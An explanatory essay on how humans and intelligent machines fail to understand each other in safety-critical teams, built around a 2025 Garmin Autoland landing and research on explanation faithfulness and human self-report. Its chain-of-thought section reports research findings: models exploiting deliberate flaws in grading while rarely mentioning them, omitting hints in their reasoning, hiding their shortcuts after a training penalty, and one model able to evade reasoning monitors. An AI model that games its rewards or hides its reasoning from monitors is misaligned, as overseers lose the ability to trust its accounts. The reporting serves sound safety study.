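# Mutual incomprehensibility between humans and intelligent machines in safety-critical teams

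## What it means for people and machines to be opaque to each other

Humans and intelligent machines are mutually incomprehensible when they share a task but each can follow only part of how the other decides. This matters most in safety-critical teams, such as a flight crew and its autopilot or a driver and a self-driving system, where a wrong decision can kill or injure someone. The operator may be unable to tell what the machine is doing or why, a problem familiar to people who have worked with complicated automation. The machine also has limited information about the operator. An emergency landing in Colorado on 20 December 2025 involved both problems.

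A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, was climbing through 23,000 feet out of Aspen with two pilots and no passengers when the cabin lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that picks an airport, flies there, lands and shuts down the engines, engaged by itself. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* transcribes a recording of the tower frequency in which a synthetic voice announces "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The aircraft landed there safely, and neither pilot had been incapacitated. Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that, according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots had chosen to leave the system on, and that its chief executive blamed the automated messages for the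 incorrect early reports.

### What each party had to go on

Autoland had very little information about the crew. After a loss of pressure a companion function, Emergency Descent Mode, first takes the aircraft down. The software then checks for a response from the pilot, and if it registers no input, Autoland activates; that is the sequence in the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a briefing from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The King Air installation has a similar cue for quieter flights: King Air magazine (2023) describes an advisory that follows when nobody has moved a Garmin control for 20 minutes. In both cases the evidence of a functioning pilot is a hand on a control. A pilot who sits in an oxygen mask and watches gives the same reading as an unconscious one. The FAA briefing does speak of "suspected" incapacitation, but the scripted broadcast leaves that word out. (The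 exact trigger on this flight is uncertain. Buffalo River's statement has the system engaging once cabin altitude passed a safe limit, and nobody has published a log of what the crew touched.)

The crew could observe much more about Autoland than it could detect about them. It announces its manoeuvres aloud in advance and draws the route on a map. But the pilots lacked information about its limits. The Air Current, which gives the fullest account of the event, found that the flight manual supplement describes the system only in outline and omits things a supervising pilot would want to know, such as the fact that Autoland cannot execute a go-around (abandon a landing and climb away to try again). Garmin had designed the system for flights whose pilots could do nothing and whose likely users were frantic passengers, so it had given little thought to what a conscious pilot would need, such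 as control of the radio. Another pilot in the area recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on 121.5 MHz, the emergency or "guard" frequency.

The tower controller had the broadcast, but the aircraft did not answer calls. The controller described the King Air to another pilot as "nordo", meaning without radio, and later cleared it to land with the words "if you can hear me". The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), which was available to controllers, states that calls to such an aircraft may go unanswered. The silence was weak evidence of the crew's condition, because it fit a conscious crew on another frequency as well as an unconscious one. *Chapter 10. Emergencies* of the FAA's controllers' handbook lists five items that an Autoland emergency may transmit: the callsign, the fact of activation, the position, the intended airport and runway, and the time remaining.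 The list does not include the crew's condition. Meanwhile, a corporate pilot who had just taken off from the same airport told AIN of hearing a voice on the guard frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask, reporting lost cabin pressure. It is unclear whether any controller heard those calls.

The controllers had information that Autoland could not use. The system does not account for closed runways, equipment on the runway or other traffic, and it will not change its route on a controller's instruction. The tower made up for this by keeping other aircraft away and closing the airport.

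The FAA announced an investigation and said the pilot had "lost communication with air traffic control", while the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, was still deciding whether the event met its criteria (AvBrief, *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*). As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have published anything further, so nearly everything known about the crew's reasoning comes from their employer.

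### The basic terms

Opacity is the degree to which another party, or the decider, cannot observe or understand the process behind a decision. The definition includes the decider because people and machines are partly opaque to themselves. On the King Air, the pilots and the Autoland software were opaque to each other in different ways. The pilots could see Autoland's route but not its failure modes. The software could detect that the pilots were keeping their hands still, but it had no access to their reasons.

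The standard model of situation awareness, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley developed in the 1990s, has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A person can be right at one level and wrong at another. A controller who believed the broadcast perceived the emergency correctly, misunderstood the state of the crew, and still projected correctly where and roughly when the aircraft would come down. The mistake did no harm because the projection did not depend on the crew's state, but it would have mattered if the controller had needed the crew to do something.

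Shared situation awareness is the degree to which team members have the same correct picture of the things they all need to know. The crew, controllers and software all had the same destination, but they did not all have the same information about whether anyone was supervising the landing. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also describes team situation awareness, the degree to which each member has the awareness that his or her own job requires. By that standard, it isn't enough for one member to know something if the person who needs it does not. A departing corporate pilot heard the report of lost pressure, for example, but the tower may not have.

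A mental model is the internal picture one party uses to predict how another party or a system will behave. Designers build an equivalent into a machine, and Autoland's represents the pilot as either responding or not responding. It has no state for a pilot who is well and has decided to watch. Buffalo River complained of a similar limit on the crew, who could use all of Autoland or none of it. It gave this "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems as one reason for the crew's choice.

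Intent is the goal and plan a person or machine is currently pursuing. Autoland repeatedly broadcast its intent, including which runway it would use. The public learned only afterwards, from a company statement, that the crew had intended to monitor and to take over if something went wrong.

Trust is willingness to depend on another party when its failure would be costly, while reliance is acting on its output, whether or not one trusts it. The flight track establishes that the crew relied on Autoland. It is harder to tell how far they trusted it. The operator listed cloud, mountains, icing and an unexplained pressure failure, and in those conditions a pilot might leave a doubtful system running because taking over looks worse. In *He Says, She Says*, flight instructors Joe and Deanna Casey disagree about whether the crew's reliance was wise. Joe Casey, who has run thousands of decompression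 exercises, finds that the pilots who cope best take hold of the controls first and that those who cope worst go straight to the buttons, and he fears the lesson others will draw from this flight. Deanna Casey defends the decision as a proper use of emergency authority, although she would probably have chosen otherwise. Neither had the pilots' own account, so they can only guess how far the crew trusted the system.

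Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the other party is in the conditions at hand. Automatic landing systems on airliners must meet a target of no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Garmin persuaded regulators to accept a lower standard for Autoland because an aircraft whose pilots have collapsed will probably crash without it. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would tell The Air Current how much lower. Let *p* be the probability that Autoland lands the aircraft safely, and *q* the probability that the people on board would. If the crew is unconscious, *q* is close to zero and almost any *p* justifies handing over control. With two conscious professionals in masks, *q* may be very high, and handing over is justified only if *p* is higher still, which the certification never had to establish.

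Experience in service is still too limited to establish *p*. FlightGlobal gave the number of equipped aircraft at the time as 1,700. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the number had passed 2,500, across more than 15 models, by October 2026. Yet *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still counted only one recorded activation outside tests. One success in one attempt rules out, at 95% confidence, only a success rate below 5%. The rest of the case for *p* has to come from Garmin's flight tests and failure analysis, which a pilot at 23,000 feet cannot review.

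### Observing, understanding and predicting

People who complain that a system is a "black box" tend to conflate three questions: whether anyone can observe the decision process, whether anyone can understand it, and whether anyone can predict its results. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others.

Twin & Turbine (2023) describes how Autoland chooses an airport. The software scores candidate runways on factors that include weather, available fuel and whether the airport has a control tower, then weights the scores and takes the best. A pilot in the cockpit can see the result as a line on a map, but not the scores. A pilot who has read the article understands the method in outline, but could not say which airport the software will choose on a given afternoon without the same weather data and weights. A passenger who knows nothing about runway scoring can predict, with fair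 confidence, that pressing the red button will lead to a landing somewhere suitable. The tower controllers were in much the same position as that passenger. They had the runway and an estimated time, which was enough to clear the traffic.

A machine may also display its present state competently but give its teammates too few signs to predict what it will do next, as the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, points out in its study of military autonomy. The map on the King Air's display showed what the system would do in the normal course of events, but gave no signs of what it would do in abnormal ones. A pilot watching a clear picture of the final approach could not have told from it that the system was unable to go around if a vehicle strayed onto the runway.

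The same three questions apply to the software's view of the crew. It could detect control inputs, but it could not determine why there were none. Its designers had assumed that the crew was incapacitated, the only explanation that implies there would be no inputs later either. That assumption did not allow for a crew ready to take over at any moment.

### Six barriers to trust

The Defense Science Board's study lists six characteristics of human-machine teams that can undercut trust even when a system is competent and reliable. The right-hand column below shows who is opaque to whom in each case, a classification the board did not make.

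| Barrier | What the board has in mind | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| The machine senses and reasons unlike a person | Different sensors and data, and algorithms that reach a decision by a path no human would take | The person's view of the machine |
| The machine lacks awareness of itself or its surroundings | It may not detect icing, false GPS signals or the fact that it has left the conditions its designers assumed | The machine's view of itself, and through that the person's view of the machine |
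| Low observability, predictability, directability and auditability | Teammates cannot see its state, anticipate it, correct it in time or reconstruct its reasoning afterwards | The person's view of the machine (directability is a matter of control) |
| Low mutual understanding of common goals | Crew and computer pursue different goals | Both |
| Ineffective interfaces | Slow channels, such as point-and-click, when time is short | Both |
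| Systems that learn | Behaviour changes until the original tests no longer cover it | The person's view of the machine |

Four of the six concern what people can see of machines, directly or at one remove. Only the entries on goals and interfaces reach the machine's view of the person, and even there the board's wording is lopsided. It calls it "critically important" for the operator to understand the machine's goals, and then adds that giving the machine a means of understanding the team's goals "may be equally important". Its example is a group of airline accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to continue an approach while the flight computer was executing a go-around. Better training, the board thought, had helped people with such conflicts, but future systems might also need more awareness of what the operator is trying to achieve. (Charles Billings, a NASA scientist who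 wrote on cockpit automation in that decade, had already asked for monitoring in both directions.)

No barrier on this list specifically covers the King Air error. The crew and the software shared the goal of getting the aircraft onto a runway, but the software misjudged whether the crew could act. The board's examples of poor awareness all concern the machine's own condition or its physical surroundings. It would be easy to add a seventh barrier for this error, or to broaden the second so that "surroundings" includes the crew.

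Opacity is partial, and even for the same machine and the same person, how much each barrier matters depends on the task. The barrier about learning hardly affects Autoland, which behaves repeatably within the limits of its certification. It matters far more for the agentic AI systems discussed in Lu, Raghu and Zhang (2026), which carry out open-ended sequences of actions while their objectives evolve. According to the paper, a human teammate is uncertain about what such a system will do, what its outputs rest on, and whether the logic governing it will stay the same over time. People's predictability also varies by task. A pilot's response to a routine altitude instruction is easy to predict from outside, but the same pilot's response to a sudden decompression is much harder to predict. In comparing the human pilot with Autoland, The Air Current calls the pilot, who may be having a good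 day or a very bad one, the "black box".

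## Why people can only partly follow a machine's decisions

Autoland is a fairly easy machine to follow. Garmin's engineers chose the factors that go into a runway's score, and someone there could list them with their weights, even though the pilots could not. Many newer machines run on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training process has adjusted over a huge set of examples. Nobody can write such a list for them, so their builders have to study them after training, much as an outsider would. This adds to the older difficulties that the person at the controls has with unfamiliar sensors, changing software and the machine's speed.

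### Computation spread over billions of parameters

A neural network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. A large language model, which learns to continue text and can then answer questions or plan tasks, has billions of parameters, and the largest have trillions. No single parameter is a rule that someone could read and approve. The parameters connect neurons, small units that each combine many inputs into one output, and every answer depends on many neurons at once.

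*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word). The test switched off as many of the weaker neurons as it could without raising the model's prediction error by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got bigger. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, which leaves more for a person to follow.

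With conventional software, reviewers can trace the paths in the code, or even prove formally that the program meets its specification. They can do much less of this with a neural network, as OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* points out. An operator can check the network's inputs and outputs. For example, a pilot can compare a proposed route with the weather radar, and a plant operator can compare a diagnosis with the gauges. Neither can check the steps in between, and a live readout of every neuron's value would not help, because nobody could interpret it in time.

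### Sensors and features unlike human ones

Some differences between the information a machine uses and the information a person uses are easy to check. *AI Must Explain Itself* (Rigillo, 2020) describes a model under development to help intensive-care doctors predict cardiac arrest. The model uses heart rate and other physiological measurements, so it cannot account for a patient who arrives at the hospital talking about suicide. A doctor who has seen the list of inputs knows this and can consider what the patient said.

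It is much harder to check which features of its inputs a network depends on. Rigillo cites a 2018 study in which some image-recognition networks relied on texture more than shape. When the researchers filled pictures of cats with elephant skin, the networks labelled them elephants. OpenAI, working with Google, found that one network told woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled it 45% of the time, and some other alterations, designed by people who had studied the network's features, worked up to 93% of the time. Someone who tested this network on ordinary kitchen photographs might never have noticed that it relied on noodles, because noodles really are a sign of a wok and its answers would mostly have been right.

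Operators are in the same position as that tester. A run of correct identifications is decent evidence that the machine's features work in conditions like those so far, but it gives operators little idea of which change in conditions would make the features fail. In military use, an enemy may also be looking for such a change. The Defense Science Board stresses that commercial systems rarely face an intelligent opponent trying to defeat them.

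Heat maps let people partly check a network's decisions. A method called RISE marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. On a photograph of a white sheep and a black sheep, it showed that the network had based the label "sheep" on the white one and judged the black one to be probably a cow. The map doesn't show why the network did this, so people still have to guess. Rigillo guesses that the training data contained few black sheep.

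### Updates and learning

An operator's mental model of a machine comes largely from experience, which goes out of date when the manufacturer updates the machine or the machine keeps learning in service. The Defense Science Board expects "teammate surprise" during operations when a learning system doesn't behave as its operator anticipated. It suggests giving human teammates a record of the machine's training, similar to a soldier's service history and rank, or having people and machines rehearse missions together.

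The analogy is a bit weak. A service history is informative because people who have done the same jobs tend to have learned similar skills, but the wok detector shows that a network can pass the same tests as a person by relying on something else. Joint rehearsal looks better, but it covers only the situations someone thought to rehearse and the version of the software that took part.

An operator can check the version number and read the release notes, but neither will show whether the update changed the one behaviour that matters for the task at hand. That takes testing, and the board struggled with how to test a system that changes itself every time somebody uses it. The simplest answer, which the board's study allows for, is to restrict the machine in service to what it has already learned. This makes the machine easier to test and understand, but it can no longer adapt, and adaptation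 may be why someone wanted a learning system.

### Speed

According to the board, planning air operations often takes several days. Staff identify objectives and select targets, intelligence officers investigate particular targets, and a commander weighs the risks before anyone coordinates the forces. At each stage, someone can stop and object. An automated planner that revises its recommendations whenever new data arrive removes many of those chances to object. The board concludes that commanders will need better automated tools to adjust to the pace, but commanders would also have to understand those tools.

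Rigillo notes that when a self-driving system meets a situation it cannot handle, the immediate handover leaves the driver too little time to switch tasks safely. At 110 km/h a car covers about 30 metres every second, so it travels about 150 metres while a driver spends five seconds working out why the system handed over control. In five seconds, a driver can check whether the system is on and whether the car is about to hit something. However good the display is, the driver has to check the reasons for the system's decisions before or after the drive.

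### Whether a machine's own account is faithful

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An operator could try to understand a decision by reading this text or having another program read it. This helps only if the text is a faithful explanation, meaning that it describes the factors that actually produced the decision.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a message implying that the model had obtained the answer without authorisation. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused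 the switch, and an honest chain of thought should have mentioned it. In these cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. When the hint involved unauthorised information or a way to cheat the grading, the figures were 20% and 29%.

Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, at roughly 2,060 tokens against 1,440, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The researchers also trained a model on harder problems and rewarded only correct answers, hoping that it would rely more on its written reasoning and so report more of what influenced its answers. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they trained models in six environments whose scoring contained a deliberate flaw. The models learned to exploit the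 flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

These models are old, and the hints were artificial. Unfaithful reasoning seems to be much rarer on ordinary questions, and the rest of a chain that omits a hint can still have value. But a hint is a fair stand-in for a stray input that should worry an operator, such as a colleague's guess typed into the log, which changes the decision but never appears in the explanation.

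Developers can accidentally make a model's explanations less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Even if an operator has learned over months that a system's explanations are dependable, retraining the system for an update can make them unreliable without making them look any different.

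Google's safety report for the model, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), states that the company avoids training directly against the monitors that read the model's reasoning. Mowshowitz takes the report to mean that Argon's reasoning is legible by default, and that the model can often defeat this monitoring when it has a motive to, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. This is somewhat encouraging, since it suggests that the model needs written reasoning for difficult problems. In one extract, Argon decides against hijacking a compiler because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper, whereas someone watching only its actions would have seen nothing wrong.

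An explanation can also mislead through its choice of facts, even when all of them are true. Rigillo recounts an experiment by Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google with a program that guesses what people have sketched. When the program failed to recognise an avocado, some users saw pictures of avocados that it had recognised, and others saw similar shapes, such as a pear. Those who saw avocados thought they understood the program better and rated it as more capable, although it had failed for both groups.

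### Whether a model can report its internal states

A model might give an unfaithful account because it has no access to the process it is describing. Language models learn from many human descriptions of thinking, so they can produce a plausible one whether or not it is connected to what is happening inside them. People cannot tell from conversation alone whether that connection exists. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by inserting a known concept into the network and then asking the model about it.

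In one example of concept injection, Lindsey recorded a model's activations (the values of its internal units) on text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations on a control text. The difference is a pattern that represents "all caps". Lindsey told the model that someone might inject thoughts into its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether the model noticed anything. In the successful trials, it immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It did this before the injection had visibly affected its output, so it could not have found the answer by rereading its own text.

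Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time when the injection was at the right layer and strength. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Even a successful trial confirms only that the model detected something and named it correctly. The model may have made up the rest of its description, such as a comment that the thought was overly intense.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as though the model had written it, and the model said the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test with the concept of bread injected into the activations from before the word appeared, and this time the model accepted the word as intentional. This answer depended on the model's internal state and wasn't just plausible talk, but it was still false, because the model had not chosen the word in either case. An operator who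 asks a machine "did you mean to do that?" may likewise get an answer that is based on the machine's internal state but is false.

The 20% figure seems to depend partly on how researchers prompt the model and how developers train it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested an open model with 32 billion parameters that ordinarily answers "no" whether or not anything has been injected. When the prompt explained how a model could have access to its earlier states, the model detected 39.9% of injections, and false alarms rose by only 0.6%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms, and the model correctly identified 71.2% of concepts that had not come up in training. That is a big improvement, but only at noticing a foreign pattern in the model's own activations.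 Explaining why it recommended a diversion to Denver is a very different task, and these experiments did not test anything like it.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also inspect the network directly instead of relying on the machine's explanation, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. For years this looked unpromising because single neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an early image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to the leading theory, superposition, a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same one wherever they don't interfere. If so, knowing what a neuron responds to reveals almost nothing about how the network works.

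In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now thinks that he and much of the field misread this evidence. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

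For a newer and larger model, Qwen3-32B, the estimate is higher. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports a preliminary audit in which about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output, counted separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models and use different standards for what counts as understood. Mowshowitz also warns in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that the increase was not like-for-like.

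*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, also found that neurons are sparse and fit short descriptions that help predict when they will fire. In one model, keeping only the strongest 7.8% or so of the neurons in the parts that were switched on for a token raised prediction error by just 2.9%. Inneratom-ai took its threshold from this result. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

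The main dispute is over how much the work implies. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture, and thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. Nanda's deeper objection is that descriptions of individual neurons are incomplete. A neuron that detects pointed objects might also contribute to a harmful plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and describing either neuron alone would not reveal this. That objection seems right, and it applies to ordinary malfunctions as much as to harmful plans.

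Interpretability tools offer limited help to an operator on shift, who wants to know whether the machine will hold its course and whether it can handle the present situation. Even a correct catalogue of neurons describes only how they behaved on the data researchers examined. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that the field set out to predict behaviour in untested situations, which is when an operator most needs help. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (Hyperdimensional, 2026) describes a near-perfect "brain scan" that supervises a model in real time, but only as a hope for when researchers have largely solved interpretability, which it considers very far off.

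Mowshowitz's summary of the Argon report lists probes and reasoning monitors among the safeguards that run while the model is in use, and Google has a dedicated team that responds to alarms from monitors of the model's reasoning and actions. Such monitors can catch recognised kinds of misuse or misbehaviour, but a pilot with thirty seconds to accept or refuse a recommendation needs to know whether it is mistaken, and a model can be mistaken without misbehaving in any way a monitor would detect.

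### Errors that are hard to predict

A learned system's track record can be hard to extrapolate, even to a question that looks almost the same. This limits how far an operator who can't follow the system's reasons can rely on its record, though some people think a track record is all trust requires. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) set out to measure how well performance carries over between similar questions, using 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran each model repeatedly to compare what it can do with what it does every time.

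The five best of 18 models were able to answer all the questions, but not consistently. On a single try, they answered 96% to 98% correctly. When allowed four tries, with one success enough, they scored 100%. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the four-try score and the consistency score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

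This undermines two assumptions that work well with colleagues. We assume that a person who can do something difficult can also do the easy version, and that a person who gets it right today will get it right tomorrow. Kelly and colleagues note that leading models have performed at gold-medal level in the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest, and that AI has assisted with formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. An operator cannot infer from these achievements whether one of these models will count the mugs correctly on the next attempt.

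The failures have some pattern. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. This matters for anyone considering connecting a general-purpose model to a vehicle's camera. The exam did not test purpose-built perception systems, which will have errors of their own. The questions are also a biased sample, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had answered its original version wrongly at least once. Error rates on easy questions in general should be lower, and they are probably falling. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by the leading models over the previous six months.

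Even when a system has a high score, the operator cannot tell from the score which answers are wrong. A system that is right 97% of the time will be wrong about three times in a shift if it is consulted a hundred times. If the reasoning given for the wrong answers is as fluent as the reasoning for the right ones, the operator cannot identify the errors from the explanations either.

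## Why people can only partly explain their own decisions

People also give fluent explanations that can be wrong. A controller can nearly always give a reason for turning one aircraft and not the other. But psychologists have found many cases in which people's stated reasons leave out something that influenced them, much as the language models in the hint experiments left out the hint. So a machine or colleague that relies on asking an operator how she decides may get an incomplete picture, even if she is honest. Experts pose a further difficulty because they may have decided without going through any reasons at all.

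### Reasons that leave out the cause

In the most famous example, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

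In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box. When asked specifically, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. These reports were not good evidence of self-knowledge either, since for one word the number of students who reported an influence was nearly two and a half times the number who had probably been influenced.

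Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an earlier experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Those who had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, all credited that one instead.

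Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, as an observer would, rather than by looking up the cause in memory. In one test, students read a passage from a novel with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted almost the same pattern. On this theory, people's reports are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A pilot who says that he turned to avoid a thunderstorm is probably correct, but he would be unreliable about whether the order of items on a menu affected his choice.

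Critics have attacked both the evidence and the conclusion. Nisbett and Wilson admitted to choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than their subjects' reports. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and thought the data could reflect demand characteristics, which are cues in an experiment that lead people to say what they think the researcher wants. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, question claims of unconscious influence more generally, because tests of what people were aware of are often inadequate.

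The stockings result has a weakness. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that people looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen more. If so, a shopper experienced a series of comparisons, and position mattered only because it set the order of those comparisons. She could deny that position influenced her and still describe her thinking accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) generalises this objection, arguing that researchers have wrongly expected introspection to reveal the causes of a decision process rather than the process itself.

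This is a good reply to the claim that people have no access to their own thinking, but it is less useful to accident investigators and designers, who usually want to know what caused a decision. For example, if operators keep choosing the last item on a list because of its position but sincerely give other reasons, the list still needs to be changed.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson had to infer the real causes by comparing groups, so they could seldom prove that a particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to do so. They showed people two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive, then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, they used a card hidden behind the chosen photograph to hand over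 the rejected face instead. Many people failed to notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect the researchers named choice blindness.

According to the British Psychological Society's account of the study, these explanations did not differ from the genuine ones in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Johansson told the society that interviews afterwards were evidence against the idea that people had noticed the swap but were afraid to mention it.

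The effect also occurs with taste and smell. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people choose between two jams or two teas and then secretly gave them the other one. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit or the teas smelled of mango and Pernod.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research. It is stronger evidence in one respect, because when people explain their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face has, that feature cannot be why they chose the other one. But the experiments mostly involve choices that people have little reason to remember. Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, describes a more serious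 case, which appears to be choice blindness in a witness identifying a suspect. The police charged the defendant, and the defence solicitor discovered the miscommunication only two years later, when reviewing the identification tapes during the appeal.

*A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (Petitmengin et al., 2013) found that people had better access to their choices after a guided interview that took them back through the process of choosing. This suggests that an investigator can learn more from a crew through a patient interview than through a questionnaire. Such interviews don't help much during the flight, when neither the crew nor the automation has time for them.

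### Expertise without a chain of reasons

Professionals at work may in one way understand their own decisions less well than shoppers do. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders and others who decide under time pressure, proposed that experienced operators rarely compare options. In his recognition-primed decision model, the operator notices a few cues and recognises the situation as a familiar type. The operator then expects certain things to happen next and thinks of an action that usually works. If there is time, the operator imagines carrying out the action, and changes it or tries another if something looks wrong. If there is no time, the operator acts without this check.

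An operator who decided by recognizing a familiar kind of situation has no chain of reasons to report. "It looked like one of those" might be a faithful explanation, but it would mean little to a colleague or a machine without the same experience. If a controller never considered an alternative, asking her why she rejected it encourages her to make up a reason.

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) suggests that air traffic controllers work much like this. They appear to have a mental library of conflicts and solutions, and to rely on the first solution that comes to mind, particularly when busy. (A conflict is a pair of aircraft that will pass too close to each other unless somebody intervenes.) Controllers also struggle to put their decisions into words, which has caused trouble for engineers who tried to base software on what controllers told them.

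Some of what air traffic controllers say about their methods does not match what they do. Earlier research relied heavily on interviews, questionnaires and still pictures of traffic, and it classed turning one aircraft in front of another as something controllers do less often or even avoid. In Westin's simulations, passing in front was the most common solution to several conflicts, and it accounted for nearly 80% of solutions to two of them. This was partly because the geometry of those conflicts favoured it, and a new display may also have made it easier to see. But trainees also passed in front half the time in a later conflict that did not favour it.

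### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst ran those simulations to see what would happen if software resolved conflicts exactly as the controller did. Engineers had repeatedly failed to get controllers to accept software that suggests how to resolve conflicts, and one theory was that it solved problems in an unfamiliar way. The researchers had to fake the matching software because none existed.

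Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland first handled a series of two-minute scenarios by hand. The series consisted of four scenarios, each in four versions, with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed so that the controllers wouldn't recognise them. About three weeks later they handled the same traffic again with what they believed was an automated adviser. It picked out an aircraft and proposed a new heading, a new speed or both, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject the proposal. Half of the 512 proposals were replays of the controller's own solution to that scenario, and the other half were a colleague's solution, which was different but also worked.

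The controllers accepted 75% of their own solutions and 57% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average against 5.9. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013), an early report on the experiment, emphasised these benefits of matching the machine to the person. Yet the controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. In the debriefing, they said they had not recognised any of the replays.

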